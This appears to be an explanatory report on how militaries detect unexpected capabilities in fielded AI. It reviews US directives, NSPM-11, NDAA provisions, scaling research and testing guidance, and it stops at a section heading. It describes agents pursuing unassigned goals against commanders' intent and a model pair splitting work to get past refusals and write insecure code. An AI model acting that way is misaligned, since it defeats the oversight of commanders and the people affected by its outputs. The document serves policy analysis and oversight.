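# Detecting unexpected capabilities in fielded military and intelligence AI

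## What an unexpected capability is and how a fielded system can gain one

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in video, steer drones, draft operational plans and search computer networks for weaknesses. An unexpected capability is something a fielded AI system can do that its testers did not record and its commanders did not plan for. Fielding means putting a system into operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments.

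Software whose programmers wrote out every rule seldom shows unexpected capabilities. Many newer military systems, however, contain a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can write, reason or produce computer code on request. Its developers cannot inspect the trained model and list what it will do, so they give it selected inputs and observe the results. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices, mostly American, British and NATO. They point out that such observation is always incomplete, so some abilities and some ways of failing appear only in use.

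An unexpected capability need not be harmful. Suppose a planning tool turns out to be able to read captured documents in a language nobody tested it on. The staff can now use it to translate, but nobody has measured how often it misreads documents or authorized that use.

### Four things that look alike from outside

When a system behaves oddly, its operator usually sees only the output, and at least four different causes can produce the same output. Three of the military examples below come from scenarios that Richard and colleagues invented as illustrations, but the example of an unexpected capability is real.

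A fault is a failure at a job the system is supposed to do. In one scenario, a planning system assigns the planning of supply, strike and intelligence collection to three AI agents (AI models with tools, and often memory, that pursue a goal over many steps). Each agent returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces, so the combined plan does not work.

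Drift is gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour after testing. In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. At each change of watch, it passes on its guesses along with sightings, without marking which is which, and the guesses influence what it does next. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

The nearest public case of an unexpected capability is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skill at finding software flaws arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that when the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried it in a controlled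 exercise, the model found vulnerabilities in nearly all the classified systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said in a hearing on 11 June, which SecurityWeek covered, that the tool "broke into" those systems, but officials later clarified that it had found flaws and had not exploited them. The case fits the definition only in part, because Anthropic discovered the skill before any agency received the model. It would have fit fully if an agency had installed Mythos as a routine upgrade without reading Anthropic's results or running its own tests.

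An unassigned goal is an aim that nobody gave a system but that its behaviour consistently serves. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may be responding to new intelligence, as it should, or it may have misread what the commander wants. The commander sees the same reordering in both cases, so a single instance proves little. It is reasonable to suspect an unassigned goal when the reordering keeps favouring one aim after the intelligence that might have justified it has changed.

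An investigator needs different records to identify faults, drift, unexpected capabilities and unassigned goals. The investigator finds a fault by comparing the system's behaviour with its requirements, and drift by comparing it with a baseline, the recorded behaviour of the system at fielding. An unexpected capability can be identified only with a list of what the testers tried, which many programmes may not have kept in a usable form. Identifying an unassigned goal requires records of a long series of decisions made under varied conditions. One event can fit two of these categories, since a system may use an unexpected capability to pursue an unassigned goal.

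### Three kinds of system now in service or on the way

Weapons with narrow autonomy can take the fewest actions. For example, a drone may hold its course when the radio link fails, or a missile may follow a target that its operator chose. Because their actions are so limited, these weapons are more likely to show faults and drift than new abilities. A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator is an autonomous weapon system, which the US Department of Defense covers in a separate directive.

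On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. The command does not exist yet and needs legislation, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing it for a target date of 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing authorities. Under the method Hegseth described, front-line operators and manufacturers are to work together in fast cycles of adaptation, each of which can change a system after testers have examined it.

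Planning and decision-support systems shape what commanders see and choose, though they do not fire weapons themselves. The best known is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. Its image-recognition models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons in reach by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026).

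Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, goes further towards autonomy. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Three regional commands take part, covering the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The release states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding, but the release does not describe the tests. Unlike Maven's image recognition, an agent decides which source to consult next, so testers looking for unexpected behaviour have to judge its whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps, tool uses and decisions in a task, as well as the final answer.

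Intelligence and cyber tools are the least visible of the three. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in April that the NSA was using Mythos, although it was unclear how. TechRepublic later reported in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the model was being used to plan offensive operations, but could not establish whether anyone had used it in a live one. General-purpose models have also spread well beyond specialists. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini in September 2026, according to the Air Force Personnel Center. A general-purpose model can attempt almost any task a person can describe, so no test team can have tried them all.

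### How behaviour changes after fielding

The most obvious way for a fielded system to gain an unexpected capability is through a new model. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a goal of "AI model parity", under which vendors should have their latest models running in its systems within 30 days of public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo, as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". A month leaves little time to find out what has changed, and the change can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute,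 described a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Both descriptions can be true, because what looks like rapid but steady progress to researchers who test every model can be a sudden jump for an agency that replaces one version with another.

New tools let an unchanged model do more. A tool is anything an agent can call on, such as a database, a sensor feed or a messaging channel. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that allocates units across a theatre. It can propose moving a repair unit between support areas or, an hour before the main attack, removing the unit that screens it. Under a conventional test plan, both count as "unit reassignments", and the tester samples only one. The units and data feeds are on record, but nobody has listed the actions an agent can build by combining them. The supply of potential tools is also growing. The Department of War (2026) also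 ordered every component, in its January memo, to catalogue its data, system interfaces and means of access at all levels of classification, to open more of them to AI.

An agent that keeps notes from one session to the next changes without anyone modifying it, so each week it differs from the one the testers saw. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Dabas and colleagues, who altered an agent's memory while holding its tools and surroundings constant. They compared the results with those of an agent without memory and traced changes in behaviour to what the agent had stored. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested state but remove the reason for having the agent, which in the naval example is to carry the picture from one watch to the next.

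A new environment matters because learned systems can perform badly in conditions unlike those of their training. Weather and terrain are familiar examples, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) stresses the behaviour of other agents that adapt. An opponent who learns how a system reacts will create situations that its testers never staged. A new environment mostly exposes faults, but it can also reveal an ability that no earlier situation required.

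Interacting agents can produce results that none of them produces alone. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that used a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one with fewer restraints. When each model was asked separately for software with security holes, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters gave the difficult but harmless parts of the work to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A safe result for each component is therefore weak evidence that the combined system is safe. However, the experimenters chose how to divide the work, so the experiment does not show that military agents would find that division on their own.

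Finally, users may discover an ability the system already had. According to research surveyed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), further training after a model's initial training often draws out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in what they do. Ordinary use can draw out such abilities too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos's behaviour before deploying it as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying conduct appeared only afterwards, in internal use that Anthropic was monitoring. Thousands of soldiers using a system for their own tasks will try more things in a week than a small test team can.

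Of these routes, a model update appears in the configuration records, but a memory, a new theatre of operations or a user's discovery does not. Richard and colleagues found that, under existing practice, a new round of testing starts only after a declared change.

### Abilities and goals that belong to a group

A network of agents may also gain a capability that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues call this an emergent capability and distinguish it from an emergent goal. A termite colony, for example, builds a mound well, though a single termite may be unable to build one. Their AI example joins three narrow programs, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together, the programs could repeatedly design and test compounds and arrive at dangerous new ones.

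An emergent goal is an outcome that a group's behaviour tends towards. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to something only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Assuming that a termite colony wants a mound predicts the colony's behaviour very well, but assuming that a single termite wants one adds little. Similarly, moderation programs on a social network might each only raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together steadily shift users' political views.

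Ability and goal can vary independently, and they need different tests. To test for a capability, the tester can give the same task to the group of agents and to its members and compare the scores. To test for a goal, the tester has to watch the whole network over time and check whether one supposed aim predicts its choices better than the agents' separate instructions do. Methods for examining a single model's goals may not work on a group.

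Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of collective agency "quite speculative". They cited simple robots that build large structures without central coordination, but in February 2025 they knew of no case among advanced agents. The incidents with AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed came later, in July 2026.

### Whether anyone can see a new ability coming

"Emergence" has another sense in research on language models, where it refers to the size of one model instead of the number of agents. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models, and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this part of the definition. Their examples included arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words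 and answering questions in Persian. On these tasks, performance stayed at the level of chance until models reached a certain size, then rose quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites the conclusion Ganguli and colleagues drew in 2022 that dangerous abilities can appear without warning if useful ones can.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Tests often count an answer as either right or wrong. When they measured the same models by the probability assigned to each piece of the correct answer, improvement was smooth, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A simple calculation shows how scoring can produce a jump. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability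 p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Suppose a task has ten steps and a system's success on each step is independent of the others. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 70%, its success rate on the whole task rises only from about 0.1% to 3%, so a tester who records only whole tasks sees almost no change. If the rate per step then rises to 90%, the rate on the whole task rises to 35%. These figures illustrate the effect and do not forecast it, because a real agent's early mistakes change every later step.

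The argument is more useful for predicting a jump in ability than for reassuring defenders about it. If breaking into a network takes ten steps, the defender is harmed only when all ten succeed, and the probability of that does climb from negligible to likely over a modest gain in skill. Scoring each step separately gives earlier warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent: using a graded score where possible, separating easy cases from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompts, and looking inside the model for measures that change before the visible jump.

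Some jumps in ability have a cause inside the network and cannot be explained by scoring alone. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw on, brought out an ability before it would have arisen in training. The paper also reports that the moment an ability appears varies at random between training runs that differ only in their starting values. Tests on one model are therefore an unreliable guide to what another model of the same size and training recipe can do.

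Attempts to forecast how well models will perform particular tasks have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as models grew on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described it as a challenge to predict performance on particular tasks reliably.

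The clearest advance came in November 2026 from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. So the researchers gave the models help, for instance the opening part of a worked solution, and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help. More help turned out to act much like a larger model. In its simplest form their law is

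accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the model's size or training computation on a logarithmic scale, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the three β are numbers that the researchers fit to the small models' results. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without help. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations they forecast the score of one trained with a thousand times as many, 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points. The standard method was 13 points too low. Over several model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

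The method has two limits for a military user. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on questions with definite answers and left long tasks by agents to future work. It also needs an existing test, with worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. It can forecast when a larger model will pass that test, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

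## Which rules require a military to look, and which systems they leave out

A military has to keep examining a fielded system after the first round of testing because nobody can reliably forecast everything it will be able to do. The main American rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It governs how the armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. The directive is best known for the principle that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its duties that bear on unexpected capabilities get less attention, and most of them are in Section 3, on testing, and Section 4, on approval by senior officials.

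### What the directive requires before and after fielding

Section 3 applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon system, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets by itself, but it is designed to engage only those an operator has selected. Testers must put both kinds through realistic trials, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This phrase is the directive's closest reference to unexpected capabilities, but the glossary does not define it, and Section 3 sets no method, minimum effort or form of record for the analysis. A programme could therefore comply with anything from a few paragraphs in a test report to months of simulation.

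The glossary defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. A new ability is neither, so a tester who looks only for failures can pass a system that meets all its requirements but also does something else. The clause on emergent behaviour requires the tester to look for more than failures.

Before full production, ordinary troops test a new weapon under realistic conditions in what the Pentagon calls initial operational test and evaluation. Afterward, the armed forces must keep collecting data from the weapon and retest it after any further changes. They collect the data "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, so that office decides how much they collect. The retesting is mainly meant to ensure that a change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also identify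 any new operating states.

The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, to stay confident that it will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by outsiders. This duty doesn't cover some discoveries a commander would want to hear about. For example, the camera software on an armed drone might turn out to recognise individual faces without making the drone more likely to hit the wrong target or easier to hijack.

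Section 4 adds a senior review for most autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Before fielding, the approvers are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to catch changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Section 3 mentions only design and environment. Adding "use" is valuable because soldiers can uncover a new ability without anyone changing the weapon.

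The directive requires the same officials to verify that tests have shown how fast programmers can correct unintended behaviour found in service, so a vendor's assurance is not enough. Separately, Section 3 requires testers of any weapon that contains AI to confirm that its autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data.

| Duty | Who must carry it out | Weapons it applies to | Can the urgent-need waiver lift it? |
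|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour | The service developing the weapon | All autonomous and semi-autonomous | No |
| Set standards for data collection after fielding | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | All autonomous and semi-autonomous | No |
| Monitor for changes that call for new tests | The owning service, with the Director and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | All autonomous and semi-autonomous | No |
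| Verify that monitoring is in place and reprogramming is fast enough | The three officials in the senior review | Autonomous weapons that need the review | Yes |
| Use the weapon as tested and approved | Combatant commanders | All autonomous and semi-autonomous | No |

In cases of urgent military need, a senior official who takes part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver can remove the review and the checks in Section 4, but not the requirements in Section 3. A weapon fielded under a waiver therefore still needs the analysis of emergent behaviour and the monitoring, but three senior people no longer have to confirm that the monitoring exists.

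### Cuts at the operational test office

Several of these duties depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people buying them. Under the directive, the Director sets standards for data collection and monitoring after fielding and decides when a changed weapon needs further trials. The Director also approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes.

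In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. In his memo, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

Testing continues because the services' own agencies run the trials. The reduction affects the people who write standards for those agencies and read their results, while standards for AI are still new. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft bill, which the article also describes, would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries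 who adapt. With half the staff, the office could still issue a good general standard, but it would struggle to follow dozens of systems whose software changes every month.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. A reconnaissance drone, a program that searches enemy networks and an agent that plans supply routes could all run on the same underlying model as an armed drone, but the directive requires the military to look for emergent behaviour only in the armed drone.

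The directive has these limits because it is meant to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, and software that cannot fire cannot cause one directly. Such software can still cause one indirectly, through the people who rely on it, and commanders now rely on it for a large share of their targeting.

The definitions create a second gap. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its designers intend. A missile that unexpectedly proved able to pick its own targets would meet both definitions. The exemption from senior review also depends on intent, because it covers semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". An unintended ability would therefore not clearly trigger a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need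 an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated but not replaced.

A rule for commanders closes part of this gap. They must use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, and may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific permission. So a commander who discovers that a missile can choose targets needs permission to use it that way, but the rule helps only after somebody has noticed the ability.

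### Three systems checked against the directive

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it dives into a target. How much of the directive applies depends on whether an operator chooses that target. If an operator picks out each vehicle on a screen, the munition is semi-autonomous, and it needs the tests in Section 3 but no senior review. If the operator specifies only a model of tank and the munition finds one itself, it is autonomous, because the Department of Defense does not count a type of target as a "specific target group". Senior officials would then have to check the monitoring and reprogramming before the munition is fielded.

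Suppose the manufacturer of the autonomous version sends new image-recognition software six months later. The service must retest it, but a new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones, enough to fall outside what the officials approved. If the software can now also tell soldiers from civilians, but operators still load only tanks as targets, the service could reasonably decide that no review is due. A working group of Pentagon officials will advise when a service asks. The directive covers this weapon well on paper, but whether senior officials review it again depends on the judgement of the service that wants the upgrade.

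The second system is a target-recommendation agent. It reads drone video and intelligence reports, ranks possible targets and suggests a weapon for each, and an officer decides. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritise selected targets, so Section 3 would apply to the agent if it came as part of a missile battery. If the same agent ran on a headquarters server and served many kinds of weapon, it seems it would not be a weapon system, and the directive would exclude it. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that includes shared software. The department describes Agent Network as a system that does not itself select or strike targets, which would fit the exclusion.

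The rules on emergent behaviour clearly cover the missile but probably not the agent, even though a change in how the agent ranks targets affects every weapon the headquarters commands. A change in one missile's seeker affects only that type of missile.

The agent does come under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Secretary adopted in February 2020 and the directive repeats. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Another, "reliable", requires testing throughout a system's life within its "explicit, well-defined uses". That scope is sensible for an image classifier, but it is the wrong place to look for a general-purpose model's unexpected capabilities, which by definition fall outside the defined uses.

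The last of the three, an intelligence summariser, condenses intercepted messages and field reports into a page for analysts. The directive does not apply to it because it is neither a weapon nor part of one. If an analyst found that it could identify the anonymous author of a message from the writing style, the directive would not require anyone to record that, measure how often it misidentifies the author, or tell other units using the same software. If the Central Intelligence Agency ran the summariser, it would fall outside the directive for a second reason, because the agency is not part of the Pentagon. Separate rules for intelligence agencies would govern its use.

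### NSPM-11 and the update to the directive

A newer document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers all three systems. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, and it binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, including a framework that required agencies to keep monitoring high-impact uses of AI after deployment. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write another governance policy for national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a further 30 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods were due about 3 October, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

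NSPM-11 groups its policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Most of its orders are meant to speed up adoption. Under assurance, agencies must make sure that the AI they use is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also test it rigorously and prevent vendors from disabling or altering it without approval.

Controllability is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. This standard is useful for unexpected capabilities because it covers any behaviour, harmful or not, and because a system that nobody can monitor fails it. But it does not by itself oblige anyone to do the monitoring.

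AI incident response is narrower. The White House defines it as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether accidental or deliberate. A summariser that has learned to identify authors has not degraded or lost or leaked data. An agent that pursues an unassigned goal may even be doing its official job better than before. To treat either as an incident, an officer would have to argue that it was a technical malfunction. The term appears in the memorandum's list of definitions but in none of its published orders, so any duties attached to it would have to come from later guidance or from the classified annex that the memorandum requires.

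The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, there was no public sign that he had issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished update may exist, because the law requires the department to brief certain committees of Congress about a change, but the briefing can stay private. Nobody outside the government can therefore confirm that the clause on emergent behaviour is still in force.

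### The argument over speed

The administration argues for faster fielding because it considers waiting dangerous. NSPM-11 says competitors are already deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. While American forces wait for approval, they may have to face those systems with older tools, without AI that could protect troops and make strikes more precise. The memorandum also blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors, and it seeks to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Hegseth had already written in his January strategy memo, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote in *The NDAA*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

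Parts of the 2023 directive support this view. Under its definition of failure, reducing risk does not mean reaching the lowest possible level by never engaging targets. Fast updates can also make a fielded system safer. If engineers take a year to approve a fix for a known defect, troops live with that defect for a year. The directive calls for rapid reprogramming, which works only if corrections can reach the field quickly.

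Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was concerned that a hurried update would weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such an incident could prompt an ally to restrict American bases, access or overflight on its territory. An adversary would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded before making it robust. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might increase these risks.

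He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from the recommendations of decision-support software, which the present directive largely leaves out. Others were whether the department had studied adversaries' interest in provoking incidents, how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

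NSPM-11 still requires rigorous testing, and Gallego accepts that the United States will field autonomous weapons. They differ over whether it is worse to field systems too early or too late. Gallego's point about bases is the hardest for the administration to dismiss, because losing one would reduce the military power that faster fielding is meant to increase. Yet he gives no example of an autonomous weapon causing the United States to lose a base, and the administration gives no figure for the lives or battles lost because of slow testing. Without such evidence, the choice remains a judgement. On either view, monitoring after fielding matters more when testers have less time beforehand.

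### What Congress has required and what it is considering

Congress acts mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year. Recent NDAAs have made the Pentagon disclose more about the directive without changing its content. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

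Section 1061 of the 2026 act added the waivers. The Pentagon must now notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting one, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the system and the expected duration. They note a loophole in that the Pentagon need not send a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A temporary exception could therefore become permanent without Congress being told.

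Section 1535 of the same act deals with capabilities that do not exist yet, and is the only part of the act that requires senior officials to think ahead about abilities that current tests do not cover. It orders the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By 31 January 2027, the committee must report to Congress on where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence, and propose a policy for evaluating and governing it. However, the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of the end of June 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for establishing it.

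For software that the directive leaves out, Section 1533 may matter more. It creates a team to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, including those unrelated to weapons. The method is due in June 2027, and the team must have assessed all "major" systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A summariser used by every analyst would easily qualify, but a target-recommendation agent used by forty officers in one headquarters would not, although its errors could be far more serious. The schedule is also slow compared with the Pentagon's goal of installing new models within 30 days of release. A model assessed in late 2027 may be out of use by the time Congress learns the result.

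The House draft of the 2027 bill could change the directive's reach. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility for force involving "autonomous systems or artificial intelligence-enabled systems". That wording is broad enough to cover mission-planning software that contributes to the use of force, though much would depend on how the Pentagon then defined the terms. The requirement is about naming the responsible commander, and it would not automatically extend the analysis of emergent behaviour to planning tools.

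The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June goes further. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a future secretary could not drop it by memo. Autonomous weapons would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. Part of the draft comes from Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which would require records good enough to review an engagement afterwards, including what the human operators did. Such records would help an investigator tell whether a system had malfunctioned or had pursued a goal it was not assigned.

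The bills also differ in what they would make people report. The Senate draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. "Unintended behaviour" could include a new ability that has hurt nobody. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee's proposal to report events in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails or performs materially worse. A harmless new ability would count under that definition only if it crossed a guardrail, and nobody sets guardrails around an ability they have not imagined. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has put a bill before the U.S. Congress that comes closer to covering unexpected abilities. It lists abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, unauthorized autonomous action and other behaviour that poses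 a significant risk, and treats them as incidents if nobody had previously disclosed them to the department.

None of this was law at the start of December. Democrats blocked the Senate version in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill in one package with a measure to keep the government funded beyond 11 December. Thune said the bill had come together well enough to pass if it could be attached to other legislation (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The provisions on AI could still change or drop out.

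### Britain and NATO

Britain's policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the ministry, including in weapons, planning tools and office software. It would cover all three systems above if the British armed forces used them. It treats assurance as continuing throughout a system's life, and makes a named senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for ensuring that AI meets the ministry's ethical principles. It does not bind intelligence agencies outside the ministry, such as GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

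In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, two of which closely follow the Pentagon's wording. Under these two, allies are to test AI throughout its life cycle, and to be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover more than weapons, but each ally decides how to apply them. Like the Pentagon's, they limit testing to a system's well-defined use cases.

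## Testing before fielding: recording what the system can do

A useful baseline records the tasks the system passed, the tasks it failed and the tasks nobody tried, because a commander needs this record to tell whether an ability is unexpected. Suppose a patrol drone starts reporting the hull numbers of ships. If the testers recorded before fielding that it could not read them, the drone has probably gained an ability. If they recorded that it could, somebody failed to pass on the result. If they never tried, nobody can tell whether the ability is new.

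### What Pentagon guidance asks testers to record

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024, contains the department's main public rules for realistic trials of AI. Testers must define the range of conditions in which a system will operate and gather evidence across that whole range. They must document unexpected or emergent behaviour and measure how often the system performs unintended tasks. They also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.

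Unlike Directive 3000.09, the manual defines emergent behaviour, describing it as unexpected behaviour that comes from "interactions of simple components within a complex AI system". A skill inside a single model fits that definition poorly. Testers should still record it, because their duty also covers unexpected behaviour that is not emergent.

A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, or to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful series of choices. The department promised to add both when test procedures for them mature.

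Two Department of Defense guidebooks offer advice on testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) introduces generative AI, describes testing it as still in its infancy, and leaves more detail to later editions. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited volunteers to work on a second version. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers machines that act physically and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act".

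A planning agent that runs on a language model is therefore not covered by the manual, because of its model, or by the autonomy guidebook, because it doesn't move anything. Its testers can still use methods from both.

### Declaring a mission envelope
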